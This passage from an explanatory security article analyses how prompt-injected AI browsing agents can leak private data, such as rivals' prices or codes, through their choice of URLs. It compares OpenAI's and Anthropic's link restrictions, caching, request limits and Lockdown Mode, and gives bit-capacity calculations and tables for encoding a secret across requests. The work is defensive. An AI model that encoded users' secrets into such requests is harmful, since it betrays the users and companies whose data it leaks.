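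Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by stopping `web_fetch` from opening links that appear only in fetched pages. Its documentation had disclosed from the start that the tool could open such links. When the tool launched in September 2025, Willison (2025) had hoped it would accept only URLs from the user and was disappointed that it also accepted URLs from other sources.

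The change may not cover every product. In August 2026, Anthropic's developer documentation still listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of URLs. Either the developer tool kept the old behaviour or the documentation was out of date. A developer can check by asking the agent to fetch a test page and then open a link that appears only on that page. Under the stricter rule, the second request should fail, probably with the error `url_not_in_prior_context`.

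### How much a choice of links can carry

Neither company's rule reduces the leak to zero, but it is possible to calculate what remains. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing one of *N* permitted URLs carries

log2 *N* bits per request.

With 36 URLs, one for each letter and digit, each request carries log2 36 ≈ 5.17 bits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, or about 19.93 bits. Since 19.93 ÷ 5.17 ≈ 3.86, the attacker needs four requests in a known order. With 1,000 URLs, each request carries about 9.97 bits, and two are enough because 1,000 × 1,000 is a million.

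By comparison, a URL in which the model can freely write 200 letters and digits carries 200 × 5.17 ≈ 1,034 bits in a single request. Restricting the model to existing URLs therefore greatly reduces the capacity, though a short secret can still leak.

The attacker can use only pages that the model is permitted to request. OpenAI's rule requires the pages to be in the index, but Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, and could use thousands. Anthropic's stricter rule requires their URLs to come from the user, a search or one of the developer's tools.

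These numbers are the theoretical best for the attacker. To send a six-digit code in four requests, the model has to convert it into a four-character code that uses all 36 symbols. Spelling it digit by digit is simpler but takes six requests. A larger set of pages also makes the model's task easier. With 1,000 pages numbered 000 to 999, it can send three digits at a time without converting them.

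The leak also works only if the server receives every request in the right order. Rehberger suggests either caching each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit never reaches the server, or forbidding the agent to visit the same full URL twice in a session. If the model leaks a six-digit code by visiting one page per digit, either measure keeps repeated digits out of the server's log. Only 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 151,200 of the million possible codes have no repeated digit, so this simple method fails for about 85% of them.

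A cleverer attacker can choose an encoding that never repeats a URL. The table shows the minimum number of requests needed to leak a six-digit code this way, with the number of different messages that many requests allow in brackets.

| What the server sees | 36 URLs | 1,000 URLs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat visits, in order | 4 (1,679,616) | 2 (1,000,000) |
| No repeat visits, in order | 4 (1,413,720) | 3 (997,002,000) |
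| No repeat visits, order unknown | 6 (1,947,792) | 3 (166,167,000) |

Caching alone hardly slows this attacker down. Its main benefit is that it limits how much data can leak over a whole session. If no visit repeats and the server can't determine the order of visits, 36 pages can leak at most 36 bits, one for each page that the agent either visits or doesn't. That is enough for a ten-digit phone number (33.2 bits) but not for a 128-bit encryption key.

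Limiting the number of requests similarly reduces how much data can leak. Anthropic offers such a limit through the `max_uses` setting, but there is none by default. Three requests, each to one of 36 URLs, can convey 46,656 different messages. That is too few to identify a six-digit code, but enough to narrow the million possibilities to about 21. Some secrets are small enough to leak in one request. The supplier may only want to know whether any rival has offered less than €4,000, and a single visit to an agreed page would tell them.

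Caching and repeat limits would not have stopped Paul's attack. Each link contained all the letters so far (`/e`, then `/el`, then `/elw`), so no URL occurred twice and the order was obvious. OpenAI's index works much better against this design, because the crawler would need to have recorded 26 + 26² + … + 26⁶ ≈ 321 million pages to cover every name of up to six letters. The index forces an attacker to use a small fixed set of pages instead, and Rehberger's suggestions help in that case.

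Requests leak no private data only if they don't depend on it. For a supplier's page with five specification sheets, the gateway could download all five before the model sees any of them. The supplier's server then receives the same requests regardless of its rivals' private prices. This becomes impractical for a page with 500 links.

### Broken links and ignored warnings

The two rules inconvenience users in different places:

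| URL | OpenAI's index rule | Anthropic's rule after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the employee | Loads | Loads |
| Composed by the model with prices in it | Triggers a warning or a search for another site | Fails |
| Found only in the supplier's page | Loads if the crawler has seen it | Fails |
| Published this morning and returned by a search | Probably triggers a warning | Loads |
| One of 36 old pages on the attacker's site | Loads | Loads if a search returned it |

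Anthropic's rule is simpler to check and doesn't need a web index, which a company building its own gateway is unlikely to have. But following links is a large part of browsing. If the supplier's product page links to a specification sheet that no search returns, the assistant can't read it until the employee pastes the address. OpenAI's rule handles such links better when the page is established, but worse when it is new or personalised, such as a quotation page created for one customer.

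A warning keeps such pages available, but it works only if the user can judge the link. Many legitimate URLs contain long strings of letters and digits, so an employee may not be able to tell an order number from encoded prices. People also get used to approving prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Most of those prompts were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests got through. But the drop in attention suggests that warnings protect people better when they are rare.

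For that reason, where another source will do, it is preferable to send the agent to a different site, which is OpenAI's first response to an unknown URL. A company can reserve warnings for pages that the employee specifically asked for, and show the readable parts of the URL beside the warning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers to rely on fixed limits on files, networks and running code rather than on permission prompts. Those limits have also failed, including through network routes that Anthropic had deliberately left open.

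People with especially sensitive data can give up live browsing. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts browsing to cached pages. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, no live browsing request then leaves OpenAI's controlled network, so the supplier's server receives no request to log. The setting also turns off deep research and agent mode and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web.

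Lockdown Mode also has gaps. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, and if one of those apps can post somewhere an attacker can read, data can leak without any suspicious URL. Users can also switch the mode off for a single chat.

Cached pages may be out of date, which matters when the employee wants today's price. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026) describes how Claude mistook an old cached copy of some documentation for the current version. Developers can turn off the cache in Anthropic's tool with `use_cache: false`, but repeat visits may then reach the server again. A reasonable compromise is to bypass the cache only for an address that the user typed and asked to refresh, since the model had no part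 in choosing it.
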